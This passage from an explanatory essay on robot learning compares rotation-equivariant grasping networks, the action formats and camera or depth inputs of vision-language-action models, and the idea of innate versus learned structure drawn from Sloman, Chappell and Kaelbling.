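where s is the image, a is the grasp and g is any shift or rotation in the plane. One network scores every pixel as a place to grasp. A second takes a small image around the best pixel and scores eight angles for the hand, 22.5° apart. Eight are enough to cover the circle, because a two-fingered gripper turned by 180° is in effect the same gripper. If the small image turns by 22.5°, the list of eight scores moves along by one place, with the last score returning to the front.

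The robot learned from scratch, without any simulated practice. It moved 15 objects back and forth between two trays and recorded each grasp as a success or a failure. After 600 attempts, which took less than an hour and a half, the researchers tested it on objects it had not seen. They compared it with two ordinary networks trained on the same number of attempts, plus shifted and rotated copies of those attempts.

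| Network | Easy objects | Hard objects | Training time per grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPG | 61.8% | 52.5% | 12.1 s |
| FC-GQ-CNN | 82.8% | 74.3% | 1.55 s |
| Equivariant | 95.0% | 87.0% | 1.11 s |

Over 600 grasps, training time totals about two hours for VPG and 11 minutes for the equivariant network. Earlier projects needed far more experience, and one used 580,000 grasps over 800 hours of robot time. Part of the difference in the table comes from improvements Zhu and colleagues made to the learning method that are unrelated to rotation. In a simulated test, though, replacing the equivariant layers with ordinary ones reduced performance more than removing either of the other two parts they examined.

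Song, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a more closely matched comparison in *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping*. They built pairs of networks that do the same amount of arithmetic, with quarter turns around the vertical axis built into one network of each pair. They chose only these rotations because gravity leaves most objects on a table standing or lying, and because handling every rotation in three dimensions takes much more computation. With the turns built in, success in simulated clutter rose from 86.8% to 89.9% in one pair, from 87.0% to 90.3% in another and from 90.9% to 93.7% in the third. These gains of about three points were much smaller than those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, probably because the networks were already good and learned from a large simulated collection of grasps.

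Training on rotated copies of the examples was not a reliable substitute. For one of the two types of planner that Song and colleagues tested, it generally made an ordinary network worse. They suggest that a network of fixed size had to learn four versions of the same grasp separately, and that these competed for its limited capacity.

Even with millions of training examples, equivariance can save time. Seo, Won and colleagues (2026), in *EquiGQNet*, trained networks on about 2.5 million simulated grasps to judge whether a proposed grasp will work. A planner may test more than a thousand candidate grasps around one object. For each candidate, PointNetGPD, an established method, transforms the scene into the hand's coordinate frame and processes it again. EquiGQNet processes the scene once and rotates the result. Because the network is equivariant, this gives the same answer as rotating the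 scene first. On a real arm clearing household objects, the two methods succeeded about equally often, at 95.2% and 94.8%, but EquiGQNet made 230 successful picks an hour and PointNetGPD made 153. In simulation, planning took 0.48 seconds with EquiGQNet and 3.31 seconds with PointNetGPD.

PointNetGPD also has rotation built in, since its software expresses every scene relative to the hand, so the equal success rates don't show that 2.5 million grasps made built-in rotation unnecessary. A better test is a variant that processes the scene once with an ordinary network, receives the hand's orientation as a list of numbers, and has to learn how to use them. With simple objects in simulated clutter, it succeeded 97.9% of the time, against 99.8% for EquiGQNet. With awkward shapes, the rates were 72.5% and 86.0%. Some of the difference may come from EquiGQNet's greater capacity, since it stores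 three numbers wherever the ordinary network stores one.

### Vision-language-action models

Unlike the grasping networks, which each do one job, a vision-language-action model can produce movements for many tasks and often for several kinds of robot. It takes images and a written instruction, such as "put the plum in the bowl". These models express movements in two main ways. OpenVLA (2024), an open model that follows Google's earlier RT-2, describes each step with seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. It divides each number's range into 256 intervals and outputs the interval as a token, as if it were a word. If the range is 10 centimetres, each interval is about 0.04 centimetres wide. Other models, such as π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA (2025), produce a sequence of future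 movements as ordinary numbers, starting from random noise as AlphaFold 3 does.

A designer also has to choose whether to describe the robot's movements as absolute positions, such as "40 forward and 30 left", or as changes, such as "2 centimetres to the left", and whether these refer to the hand or the joints. Jiang and colleagues converted the same demonstrations into all four formats. Changes in the hand's position gave the best results, and absolute positions of either kind were noticeably worse. Including the camera's position improved results in every format.

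Even a change such as "2 centimetres to the left" needs a coordinate frame, and the models' training data don't share one. Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from many laboratories that was used to train OpenVLA, leaves the robots' coordinate frames unaligned. The same seven numbers can therefore move two robots in different directions, so a model has to infer from the picture which robot it is controlling and where the camera is. This inference failed when Jiang and colleagues varied the background.

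The SmolVLA results show that knowing the camera's position still helped after prior training on other robots. SmolVLA has only about 450 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest models need this information. There is similar evidence about depth. *SpatialVLA* (2025) estimates the distance to each part of the image and adds its three-dimensional position to the model's input. *Spatial Forcing* (2025) instead trains a model's internal activity to resemble that of a network built for three-dimensional reconstruction, so the finished robot needs no depth sensor, and reports that this speeds up training by up to 3.8 times. Three-dimensional information therefore still seems to help, but a designer can supply it only during training. Most large collections of robot recordings contain only colour images, so it is hard to test what depth would add with the same amount of data.

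### Competent at birth, or born to learn

In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), the computer scientist Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell drew on animals to decide what to build into a robot. Precocial animals, such as chicks and deer, can do much of what they need soon after birth. Altricial animals, such as crows and humans, are born helpless and learn most of their skills, but end up able to do things no ancestor did. Sloman and Chappell treat these as ends of a spectrum and say that one animal can have skills of both kinds. They argue that evolution has given altricial animals mechanisms for exploring the world in small pieces and combining what they find, rather than only a general ability to learn.

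The conventional arm's knowledge of its body is precocial, or built in, while the soft robots' is altricial, or learned. A built-in model suits rigid arms because a factory produces thousands with the same dimensions, so one model serves them all. Soft material changes with use, so a model written at the factory would go out of date. Li and colleagues' random commands resemble the exploration of a helpless young animal, and the built-in geometry of space fits Sloman and Chappell's claim that such learning needs prepared mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues' robot also supports this claim, since it started with no grasping skill and learned quickly because of what its designers had given it.

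The camera's position doesn't fit well on the spectrum from innate to learned. It differs in every installation, so a factory can't supply it in advance, and a policy that has to learn it needs many more views. Measuring the position on site and giving it to the policy as an input worked best in the experiments. The designers built in the format of that input, a line for each pixel, but not the values. An animal has nobody to measure the position of its eyes with a printed marker, although it can sense which way they are pointing.

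In *The foundation of efficient robot learning* (*Science*, 2020), the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling argued that a robot in the real world must learn from few examples, apply what it learns widely, combine it with what it already knows, and keep learning. This requires built-in structure, but she warned against building in too much detail. Her example of the right kind of structure is convolution, a single general assumption that helps with almost any image. She wanted researchers to find a small number of other structures as general as that.

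Rotational equivariance is close to what she describes. It is a single assumption that applies to any object, and with it 600 grasps were enough. But the versions that worked best were less general than convolution. Zhu and colleagues' assumption holds only for a camera looking straight down, because from an angle a plum farther away looks smaller. Song and colleagues chose their four rotations for objects on tables, so those rotations would be of little use to a robot picking fruit from a tree. Seo and colleagues' method handles every rotation. It takes 0.48 seconds to plan, against 0.25 for a network that skips the alignment, but that network succeeded much less often on difficult shapes.

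The other two cases suit her proposal better. A line through space for each pixel describes any camera, and a Jacobian describes any body whose response a camera can see. In both cases, the designers chose a general format and left the particulars to be measured or learned. The conventional arm uses the same formats, but an engineer wrote down the numbers.
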